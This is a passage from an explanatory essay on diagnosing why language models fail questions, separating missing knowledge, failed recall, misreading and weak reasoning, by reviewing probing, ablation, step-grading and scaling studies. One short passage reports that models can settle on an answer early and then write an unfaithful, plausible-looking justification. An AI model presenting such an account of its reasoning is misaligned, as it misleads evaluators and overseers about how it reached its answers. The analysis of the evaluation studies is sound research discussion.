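Most of the gap may come from the mix of benchmarks rather than from weak reasoning. MedXpertQA, a very hard exam, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the others. Even on knowledge-heavy questions, DeepSeek-R1 got just 37.5% right in MedXpertQA, compared with 93.2% in MedQA, an easier exam.

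The published scores allow a correction for this. If DeepSeek-R1 had done as well on each benchmark's reasoning-heavy questions as on its knowledge-heavy ones, it would still have scored only about 66% on the reasoning-heavy group, because more of those questions come from benchmarks where it scores lower. The mix of benchmarks therefore accounts for 9.5 of the 11 points in its gap and, by the same calculation, about 10 of GPT-4o's 14.5 points. These are estimates, since MedBullets has only seven knowledge-heavy questions in each of its two versions, but they suggest that reasoning explains little of DeepSeek-R1's gap.

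Training on one group of questions can also improve scores on the other. Thapa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 7,627 hard, reasoning-heavy questions. Its score rose by 1.9 points on reasoning-heavy questions and by 3.1 points on knowledge-heavy ones. Better recall or a general improvement at answering exam questions could explain this.

A larger problem is that the classifier uses only the question. A model trained on hundreds of similar cases may answer the question about the mechanic from recall alone, so an evaluator has to examine how a particular model behaves to learn what it needs to answer a question.

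### Questions that need more thinking

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, the paper that introduced KRUX, sorts questions by whether more thinking effort helps a model answer them. Li and colleagues gave 15,567 science questions to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, first at low thinking effort and then at high. They kept the 1,260 questions that at least one of the models got wrong at low effort and right at high effort, and named this set SciReas-Pro.

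One of these questions starts with 49 grams of potassium chlorate, which releases oxygen when it breaks down. The oxygen reacts with an impure metal, and the model must calculate how much carbon would turn the product back into pure metal. Each calculation depends on the result of the one before. The researchers left out a question that asks which of four molecules has a certain symmetry. A model can answer it by checking each option against what it remembers.

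Li and colleagues reason that the model had the same knowledge in both settings, so thinking must have made the difference. As a check, human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The figure from a judge model was 91%.

That check is less informative than it seems, because the selection of questions had already ruled out most knowledge gaps before the reviewers began. The same model later answered each question correctly, so unless it was lucky, it must have had the facts. The extra thinking could have improved the model's reasoning or helped it recall a fact, and the reviewers' two categories don't separate these possibilities.

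Recall is a serious possibility, because longer thinking helps models retrieve facts they have stored. The paper's own KRUX experiments also suggest this. For example, thinking raised Qwen3-14B's score from 9% to 12% on *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of short factual questions about Korea. If Li and colleagues had included those questions, the filter would have passed some of them into SciReas-Pro as examples of hard reasoning, although they ask for a single fact.

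Other questions get into SciReas-Pro by luck. A model that guesses among four options at both effort settings has a 19% chance of being wrong on the first and right on the second. But luck can't explain the whole set. GPT-5, which wasn't used to choose the questions, gained 3.0 points from high effort on the full collection and 12.2 on SciReas-Pro. Part of the difference between those gains would appear with any set of hard questions, since easy ones leave no room for a gain.

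Rerunning the low-effort model with the needed facts in the prompt would help to separate recall from reasoning.

### Grading the steps

An evaluator has much more to examine when a wrong answer comes with written reasoning. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to divide each chain of thought into steps, then gave the chain one score for its facts and another for its progress towards the answer.

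For the first score, GPT-4o turns the fact in each step into a query, searches medical textbooks, and decides whether the step agrees with what it finds. If there are *t* steps, and *c*ᵢ is 1 when step *i* agrees and 0 when it does not, then:

Knowledge Index = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ) ÷ *t*

The second score uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a piece of text is to a language model. For a one-token answer it is 1 divided by the answer's probability, so a probability of 25% gives a perplexity of 4 and certainty gives 1. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the correct answer before the first step (PPL₀) and again after each step, then averaged the falls:

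Information Gain = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] ÷ *t*

They used a separate model, an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to measure perplexity, so that no model would be grading itself.

Suppose a model explains the cheering for Ruiz in four steps, and the perplexity of "a run scored" falls from 8 to 6, 5, 3 and 2. The Information Gain is the average drop, (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5. If one step wrongly states that a runner may leave before the catch, the Knowledge Index is 0.75. But that step can still raise the Information Gain because it suggests that a run scored. Wu and colleagues keep the scores separate because the same sentence can lower one and raise the other.

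There is a catch in the second formula. Each perplexity in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel:

Information Gain = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) ÷ *t*

The score depends only on the start, the end and the number of steps. If GPT-4o had divided the same explanation of Ruiz's fly ball into eight steps, the score would have been 0.75 instead of 1.5.

The table shows averages for models with 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B for medicine and a mathematical version of it for maths. They did not calculate a Knowledge Index for maths.

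| Training | Knowledge Index, medicine | Information Gain, medicine | Information Gain, maths | Accuracy, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 40.5% |
| Copying worked solutions | 63.4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 61.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training a model to copy worked solutions adds knowledge but harms reasoning, because it cut Information Gain by an average of 37%. Adding 60% more steps to the reasoning chains would alone produce the same fall, and the researchers note that this training adds redundant steps. In maths, accuracy rose by 11 points while Information Gain fell. The score seems to measure how concise a chain is at least as much as how good its reasoning is.

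The Knowledge Index gives a clearer result. Wu and colleagues gave medical training to both the ordinary model and a copy that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, mostly about maths and code. After training on worked medical solutions, the copy answered 38.1% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary model. Its Knowledge Index was also lower, at 56.5 against 63.4, while Information Gain hardly differed. So the copy's weakness in medicine seems to have more to do with facts than with reasoning, at least in this pair of small models.

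Reinforcement learning raised the Knowledge Index even though it gave the model no written medical explanations to copy. Wu and colleagues suggest that it teaches a model to drop lines of reasoning that contain false facts. In their example, a patient has hearing loss after chemotherapy. A model trained only on worked solutions blamed carboplatin and described the wrong mechanism for it. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly chose cisplatin.

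A model can have a high Knowledge Index and still be missing a fact, because the score covers only what the model wrote. In another example, a model chose the eye drug fluorometholone without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. Its answer was wrong, but it got full marks for knowledge because every fact in its reasoning was correct.

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) addresses this by also measuring how many of the needed facts appear in the model's reasoning. When Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly, 85% of the facts it used were correct, and it included 83% of the facts it needed. When it answered correctly, the figures were 99% and 93%. The second measure still can't separate facts the model doesn't know from facts it knows but failed to recall.

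### Right answers with wrong reasons

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, graded reasoning on ConceptARC. In these puzzles, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A second model read only the reasoning and judged whether the first had understood the idea behind the puzzle. Across 160 puzzles with three attempts each, the judge's verdict did not match the correctness of the answer in 38% of the 480 evaluations.

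That figure includes both correct grids from faulty reasoning and incorrect grids from sound reasoning. It also includes the judge's own mistakes. A judge that was wrong 15% of the time would produce 15% disagreement even if answers and understanding always matched.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) counts the two cases separately for OpenAI's o3. With low effort and programming tools, o3 gave the intended rule for only 67.5% of the text grids it got right. For another 24.2%, it gave a rule that worked but wasn't the intended one, and for the rest it gave a wrong rule.

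When o3 got a grid wrong, it had still stated the intended rule 6.5% of the time if the grids were given as text and 28.5% of the time if they were given as images. The share was higher with images probably because o3 more often found the rule but misread the picture. An evaluator who saw only the wrong grids would have mistaken many of these reading failures for reasoning failures.

All these grades describe the written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answer. A model can settle on an answer early and then write a plausible justification for it. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which models gave unfaithful explanations of this kind.

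A model can also do useful computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. For example, repeating "Let me think" improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall. An evaluator who graded only the written reasoning would miss that computation.

One way to check a chain is to insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the explanation of the cheering now says there were two outs and the model still answers that a run scored, the model probably wasn't relying on that sentence.

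### Removing part of the model

Looking inside the model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, damaged a model on purpose and measured which benchmarks suffered, a technique called ablation. They worked as follows:

1. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge recall, and had o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each.
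2. For each ability, they estimated how much every weight mattered to the model's answers. The estimate multiplies the weight by the rate at which the model's error changes with it, and ignores the sign.
3. They set the top 1.024% of weights for that ability to zero, but only in the feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model.
4. They ran the damaged model on ten standard benchmarks.

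To compare benchmarks, they divided the loss by how far the undamaged model had been above chance:

Ability Impact Score = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) ÷ (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score of 1 means that the model fell to the level of guessing, and 0 means that it lost nothing.

Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, often not the expected ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, depended more on knowledge recall than on quantitative reasoning, and LogiQA, a logic test, depended only modestly on deduction. Removing the weights for knowledge recall raised the model's LogiQA score by one or two percentage points. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that outside knowledge was distracting the model, but the gain is only about 7 to 13 of 651 questions, so it could be noise.

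These conclusions assume that each set of weights mainly serves the ability it is named after, but the published scores cast doubt on this. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowered Llama's accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact score of 0.04. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, it lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact score of 0.24. If the removal had affected mainly arithmetic, it should have hurt performance on the maths problems more than on the factual questions.

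One explanation is that feed-forward layers store many of a model's facts, as earlier research suggests, so damaging them removes knowledge whichever ability the researchers target. Including the other layers would not have helped, because when Kim and colleagues did so, accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 10% and the model produced repetitive, incoherent text.

They repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and describe the three models' profiles as broadly consistent. The average similarity was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is weak evidence of agreement, because a model that relied equally on all ten abilities and one that relied on only five of them would score at least 0.69.

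### Reading the answer before the model writes it

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues compared the scores of 16 open models on 24 benchmarks. They also examined the internals of a few of the models with linear probes and other tools, without altering the models.

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting something from that list, here which option is correct. The researchers recorded the numbers at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They fitted the probe on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest.

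They did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B on four benchmarks. On two sets of factual questions, SciQ and BioMixQA, the probes got steadily better through the middle and later layers. On LogiQA and MathQA, probes for Llama and OLMo stayed close to the score from always choosing the most common letter. Qwen was a partial exception:

| Benchmark | Qwen probe's gain over always choosing the most common letter |
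|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 69 points |
| BioMixQA (biomedical facts) | 22 points |
| MathQA or LogiQA (reasoning) | 11 to 18 points |

The researchers had used a different prompt for each kind of benchmark, so they swapped the prompts and ran the probes again. The difference between the two kinds remained.

The model seems to have the answer to a factual question almost as soon as it finishes reading, but to work out the answer to a reasoning question as it writes. Qwen's scores on MathQA fit this interpretation, rising from 38.6% with the standard prompt to 83.3% with a chain of thought. If the model often has the answer to a factual question before it writes the first word, a chain of thought may add little, which is another reason not to treat that chain as a record of how the model found the answer.

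But a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. Wang and colleagues point out that the model may hold it in a form that a simple formula can't read. Even when a probe finds the information, the model may not use it.

### A signal that depended on the last word

Another measurement in the same study shows that internal evidence can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of Qwen2.5-7B's internal values that were close to zero at the end of each question, for all 24 benchmarks. In the lower layers, this share differed clearly between benchmarks, as if each kind of task had its own pattern.

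The researchers then tested whether the length or ending of the questions explained the signature. Adjusting for length barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences between benchmarks shrank and the correlation with the original ranking dropped to 0.37, so much of the signature had come from how the questions ended. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly with either the original endings or the added one, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the two from this measurement.

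They also tracked how widely the model spread its attention over the text as it answered. On three benchmarks, the spread varied more from word to word in wrong answers than in right ones. This variation might help flag unreliable answers, but it doesn't show whether a fact or a reasoning step was missing.

### None of the above

In their last test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Across six models, two benchmarks and two kinds of prompt, accuracy fell significantly in all 24 comparisons, with a median fall of 34.6 points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, so the phrase itself didn't confuse the models much.

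Wang and colleagues interpret the large fall as a sign that models match options to what they remember instead of deriving an answer. On MathQA, a chain of thought reduced the fall for several models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3. This supports their interpretation, because a model that has calculated the answer can detect that it isn't among the options.

For factual questions, another explanation is that the correct option also acts as a cue, like the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. A model might recognise a chemical's name in a list but fail to produce it unaided, so when the name is removed, it picks the most plausible remaining option. That would be a failure of recall rather than reasoning. Models may also be reluctant to choose "none of the above", which an evaluator could check by asking the same questions without any options.

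In the same study, chains of thought raised reasoning scores for 14 of the 16 models but made no significant difference to knowledge scores. The cue may explain why they didn't improve knowledge scores, despite the evidence that thinking helps recall. Most of the knowledge benchmarks were multiple-choice, and a model that can see the right answer needs less help recalling it.

### Assumptions, costs and causes

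These methods differ in price and in the kind of evidence they give:

| Method | Main assumption | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (Thapa and colleagues) | The wording shows what any model has to do | Over 2,000 expert labels, then very little | Association |
| Comparing low and high effort (SciReas-Pro) | Extra thinking improves reasoning and not recall | Two runs per question for each model, about $1,000 in all | Thinking caused the success, by an unknown route |
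| Grading steps (Wu and colleagues) | The written steps produced the answer | Several calls to a judge model per step | Association |
| Removing weights (Kim and colleagues) | The removed weights serve one ability | About 30 GPU-hours per model | The damage caused the loss, but which ability it removed is unclear |
| Linear probes (Wang and colleagues) | The model uses what the probe can read | Little for a small model | Association |
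| "None of the above" (Wang and colleagues) | Models have no bias against that option | One more run per question | Losing the option caused the fall, for an unknown reason |

The dollar figure is the published cost per question multiplied by the number of questions in the collection. The GPU figure is based on the assumption that each of the ten abilities took the 25 minutes on eight processors that Kim and colleagues report.

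Ablation and probing require a model's weights, so outside researchers can't use them on models that companies keep private. Anyone can grade a model's written reasoning if the company shows it in full. All the internal results here come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may organise their knowledge differently.

Probes could also support claims about causes if researchers changed the internal values that the probes identify. One way to do this is activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from a run where the model succeeds into one where it fails. Suppose a model answers correctly with the rule about runners in its prompt and wrongly without it. If copying a few values from the first run made the second succeed, those values would be part of the cause of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues did no such experiment and describe their findings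 as associations.

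## What each kind of failure says about future gains

If each kind of failure has its own remedy, an evaluator who knows why a model fails should be able to predict which changes will help it:

| Failure | Remedy | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | A larger model, more training text or access to search | The model answers more questions about rare facts |
| Recall failure | Longer thinking | The model recalls more of the facts it has stored, but no others |
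| Reading failure | Better handling of long texts | Scores rise most when the prompt is long |
| Reasoning failure | Training on reasoning | Scores rise even when the prompt already contains every fact |

The prediction about reading fits the VELD-QA results, in which extra pages hurt the older Gemini 2.5 models far more than GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models. The other predictions take more work to test.

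### Larger models or more text

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × *p* × *t* calculations, where *p* is the number of parameters (weights) and *t* is the number of tokens of text. With a fixed number of calculations, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by giving it less text. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or a model with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

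Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training text for two skills, answering factual questions and writing code. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on nine computing budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ calculations, and tested them on 19 datasets. For each budget, they fitted a curve to the models' errors to find the model size with the lowest error. Answering factual questions worked best with larger models than general text prediction did, while writing code worked best with smaller models trained on more text.

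The training text was about 58% factual documents and 20% code, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers varied the factual share from 22% to 85% and the code share from 11% to 84%. Raising either share increased the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares factual questions still needed a larger model than code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A programming rule applies to many programs, but knowing when one bridge opened doesn't help a model work out when another did.

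This supports the prediction that size helps most with knowledge, but the study used code as a stand-in for reasoning, and reasoning about a story may scale differently. The researchers also varied the training text only at the smallest budget. The preference for larger models was strongest at small budgets, so the experiment can't show how large the difference would be for today's leading models.

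### Better training without more parameters

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well known to very obscure, and tested open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 15 points. At a fixed size, a later release date made no clear difference.

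Li then made the same comparison with scores that developers had published for four standard tests:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (a broad, difficult exam) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (an easier exam) | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

At that rate, a model of unchanged size would gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year and almost nothing on SimpleQA. Developers have evidently found ways to make models of the same size reason better, but not to make them recall many more rare facts. Wang and colleagues also found that knowledge scores rise more steadily with size than reasoning scores do.

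Li's own questions exaggerate how closely knowledge follows model size. Li tried to remove ambiguous questions by dropping any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, but this also removed some evidence against the pattern. SimpleQA avoids this problem but has results for only ten models. GPQA is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, since KRUX showed that small models often fail it because they don't recall the facts they need.

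### Why small models lose rare facts first

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain the effect of size with a simple mathematical model. A network has room for a limited number of features, which are patterns it can use to reduce its errors. Each feature has a utility:

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces error on that task

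The best network with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%. The first feature of each task reduces error by 1 unit, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/9, and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth overall. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task, however long it trains, and would need room for a fifth to start learning the rare one.

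A small network learns something from a rare example but then loses it. The researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Small networks learned part of the task each time it appeared, but updates from the common tasks erased that learning before it appeared again. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those tasks caused only small updates and the networks retained what they had learned of the rare one. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern when the researchers added new tasks to their ordinary training text.

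Only the larger language models learned the complex tasks as well as the rare ones, so a larger model may also reason better. This complicates the first row of the table, because a larger successor fixing an error doesn't by itself show that the original problem was a missing fact. Limited room for facts also doesn't always make small models favour reasoning, though *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Barron and White in which it did.

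### When longer thinking stops helping

Calderon and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether thinking fixes recall failures. With thinking, reasoning models recovered roughly half of the facts they had stored but could not reliably recall, compared with only 5–20% of facts they had apparently not stored. So the diagnosis predicted fairly well which failures thinking would fix. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3.

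Making a model think for longer usually adds much less than letting it think at all. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. When o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3–5 points between low and medium effort on questions that required combining facts, but nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the lower limit had cut their reasoning short.

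Longer thinking also led some models to guess more. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 points. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers came from questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, it went from dating an event "maybe in 2005" to being fairly confident in that date, without finding any evidence.

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limit. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and nothing else the model knows helps to choose between them. If *I* is the amount of information about the answer in the trained model, then however long the model thinks:

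chance of error ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) ÷ log *m*

For a person's birthday that never appeared in training, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. This is a loose bound, since guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. Search can get past the limit because it brings in new information.

The formula doesn't show that missing facts caused the flat scores. Zhao and colleagues didn't check which facts the models had stored, and for a stored fact *I* may be large. The models may have had the facts but been unable to reach them by thinking longer. Gekhman and colleagues also found that adding meaningless filler helped Gemini 2.5 Flash only up to about 2,048 tokens, after which adding more made the results worse.

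Training could change when thinking stops helping. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, an instruction to think step by step slightly improved recall but lowered maths accuracy for three models. The models had apparently learned to reason well about maths by default, but not to search their memory as well as they could. Reinforcement learning improved that search.

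### A medical model without the right artery

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, found a similar limit in medicine. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 on medical questions with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose as they allowed more thinking, up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell. Making the models continue by adding "Wait" where they would have stopped brought little benefit.

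One question required the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The smallest of the three versions wrote the longest reasoning and still got the answer wrong. The versions with more training examples or more parameters had the fact and needed less reasoning. On another question, about which artery blocks the ascent of fused kidneys, a model first gave the right answer. After "Wait" prompted it to think again, it recalled something false and changed its answer.

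| Version | Parameters | Worked solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5, with chain of thought | 7 billion | 0 | 53.4% |
| m1 | 7 billion | 1,000 | 57.8% |
| m1 | 7 billion | 23,000 | 60.3% |
| Original Qwen2.5, with chain of thought | 32 billion | 0 | 61.0% |
| m1 | 32 billion | 1,000 | 68.2% |

The researchers conclude that missing knowledge was the main bottleneck. The examples fit, but there are only a few, and the researchers don't report asking the smallest model about the artery directly. It might have known the fact and failed to recall it. The plateau also has a simpler explanation. Most worked solutions were around 1,000 tokens long and few exceeded 3,000, so the models had little practice at using more tokens.

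The thousand worked solutions raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.3 points and the smaller one's by 4.3. A thousand solutions can't teach much medicine, so they probably helped both models use knowledge they already had, and the larger model had more of it. This suggests that the benefit of reasoning training depends on the knowledge a model starts with.

### Training on reasoning

Yu and colleagues' experiment with historical dates is better evidence for the last row of the table, because reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-7B much better at combining facts without adding much to its knowledge. But similar training also improves recall, so a gain after reasoning training doesn't prove that the original errors were reasoning failures. An evaluator can check whether they were by testing the model with the facts in the prompt, both before and after the training.

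Tests of reasoning have also become much easier for the leading models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. These percentages can't be compared directly, because someone could write harder puzzles or easier factual questions. But they show that better reasoning has not made rare facts easy to recall, as predicted in the table.

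### What search adds

A model with a search tool doesn't need to have stored every fact. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. With search, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left its accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 points. More thinking therefore helped when the model could use it to find and examine new evidence.

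At its best, GPT-5 mini still failed to answer 47% of the questions correctly. It answered 8% wrongly and declined to answer 39%, so most of its failures were questions for which it had not found an answer it was confident in. Newer models seem to struggle more with choosing and using information than with finding it, as with GPT-5.5's errors in *Question's Gambit*.

Search also narrows differences between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions that models must answer from memory. Its creators checked that the answers were in Wikipedia and kept questions that several open models had found hard. A separate set allows search. The table shows *The FACTS Leaderboard*'s accuracy figures for five models from 2025:

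| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns use different questions, so subtracting one from the other would not give the effect of search, but the gaps between models are still informative. Claude Opus 4.5 was 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro from memory but only 11 behind with search. Some of the 46-point gap may reflect refusals to answer rather than missing knowledge. Bojie Li warns that a model's tendency to refuse can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge.

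In comprehension tasks, search should help most when a text leaves out a fact and the model can detect that it is missing. For example, a model is unlikely to look up the rules of baseball if it detects nothing odd about a crowd applauding a good catch.

### Does one general ability explain everything?

Diagnosing the cause of each failure may be unnecessary for predicting future gains. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a single overall score might predict those gains almost as well.

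*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, supports this objection. Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The first such sum, or component, captured about half the variation and gave every listed test a positive weight. The second was much weaker and only borderline significant. It separated models good at computer-based work but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite strengths. Several Claude models were at one end and several OpenAI models at the other, hence "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

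Epoch AI found that models' scores on tests from the same category, such as maths, were only a little more correlated than their scores on tests from different categories, with median correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 respectively.

But correlated scores don't have to come from one underlying ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but feeding a child more won't teach new words. Similarly, a developer might make a model larger, give it better data and train it to reason in one release, improving separate abilities at the same time. Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. Scores would look much the same in its "deep"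 world, where improving one underlying ability improves everything.

Epoch AI's analysis also provides little evidence about knowledge in particular. Its 12 most heavily weighted tests mostly cover maths, programming, puzzles and games, and none is a simple test of factual recall. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI filled these in using the scores of similar models. This could make the scores look more alike than they are.

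Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.8 and 62.1 overall on *The FACTS Leaderboard*, but Gemini was 7 points ahead when answering from memory and GPT-5 was 14 points ahead when using search. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older and very large model, did well on its knowledge index despite ranking below newer models on general tasks. MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b had the opposite profile. The index penalises wrong answers, so part of the contrast reflects how readily each model guesses.

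A general score is probably good enough to predict whether next year's leading model will beat this year's, but it is less useful for predicting how a particular change will affect a particular model.

### A forecast for two models

Suppose that models A and B both score 60% on a comprehension task. An evaluator diagnoses their 40 errors per 100 questions as follows.

| Cause of error | Model A | Model B |
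|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 24 | 6 |
| Recall failure | 6 | 6 |
| Reading failure | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning failure | 6 | 24 |

The evaluator also needs to know how many failures of each kind a change will fix. If *e* is the percentage of all questions that a model fails for one reason, and *r* is the share of those failures that the change repairs, then:

predicted score = current score + the sum of *e* × *r* over all causes

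Suppose that search repairs half of the knowledge gaps and half of the recall failures. Suppose also that reasoning training repairs half of the reasoning failures and a third of the recall failures. For model A, search would add 24 × ½ + 6 × ½ = 15 points. The full set of forecasts is:

| Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 75% | 66% |
| Reasoning training | 65% | 74% |
| Both | 79% | 79% |

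A forecaster who knew only that both models scored 60% would have to predict the same gain for each, and would miss a nine-point difference if the developer added only search or only reasoning training. But if the developer made both changes, the models would end up equal, and knowing the diagnosis would not improve the forecast. A general score could therefore predict most releases well, even if the diagnosis is correct, as long as most releases include both changes.

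Real errors often have more than one cause. If model A reasoned badly about a third of the questions for which search found the missing fact, search would fix only 8 of its knowledge gaps instead of 12, and its score would rise to 71%. Search could also lower the score by giving the model misleading documents. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the repair rates from experiments on similar models, and the forecast can be no more accurate than those estimates.

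### Why progress can look sudden

Models could show a knowledge threshold like the one O'Reilly and colleagues found in students, even if the models' knowledge grows steadily.

Suppose that a question requires five facts, that the model reasons perfectly, and that knowing one fact makes it no likelier to know another. If it knows each fact with probability *k*, it answers correctly with probability *k*⁵:

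| Facts known | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Knowledge rises by ten points at each step, but the first step adds 5 points to the score and the last adds 26. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the last model had suddenly learned to reason. In practice, a model that knows one fact tends to know related ones, so the scores would rise less steeply.

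Recall of single facts may also have a threshold. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. α, β and γ are estimated from the data. Quality stays near zero while a model is too small for a topic, then climbs, then levels off. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in size raised quality by about 0.22 to 0.24 within three of the four model families.

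A model must be larger before its scores rise steeply on a rarer topic. Because this happens at a different model size for each subject, a test on one obscure subject can show a jump where a test covering many subjects shows a gradual rise. For a similar reason, general reading tests are slow to reflect what schools teach.

### How to test the forecasts

A fair test would diagnose an older model's errors, predict its successor's gains, and only then look at the successor's results. It could work like this:

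1. Give the older model several hundred unpublished questions, each with a list of the facts it needs.
2. Diagnose each failure by asking about the facts separately, supplying them in the prompt, switching thinking on and shortening the text.
3. Estimate repair rates from other pairs of models, and publish a forecast for each kind of failure.
4. Publish a rival forecast based only on the models' overall scores on other tests.
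5. Give the successor the same questions and compare the two forecasts' errors.

To allow for luck, the evaluator should also rerun the older model and subtract the number of failures that don't recur.

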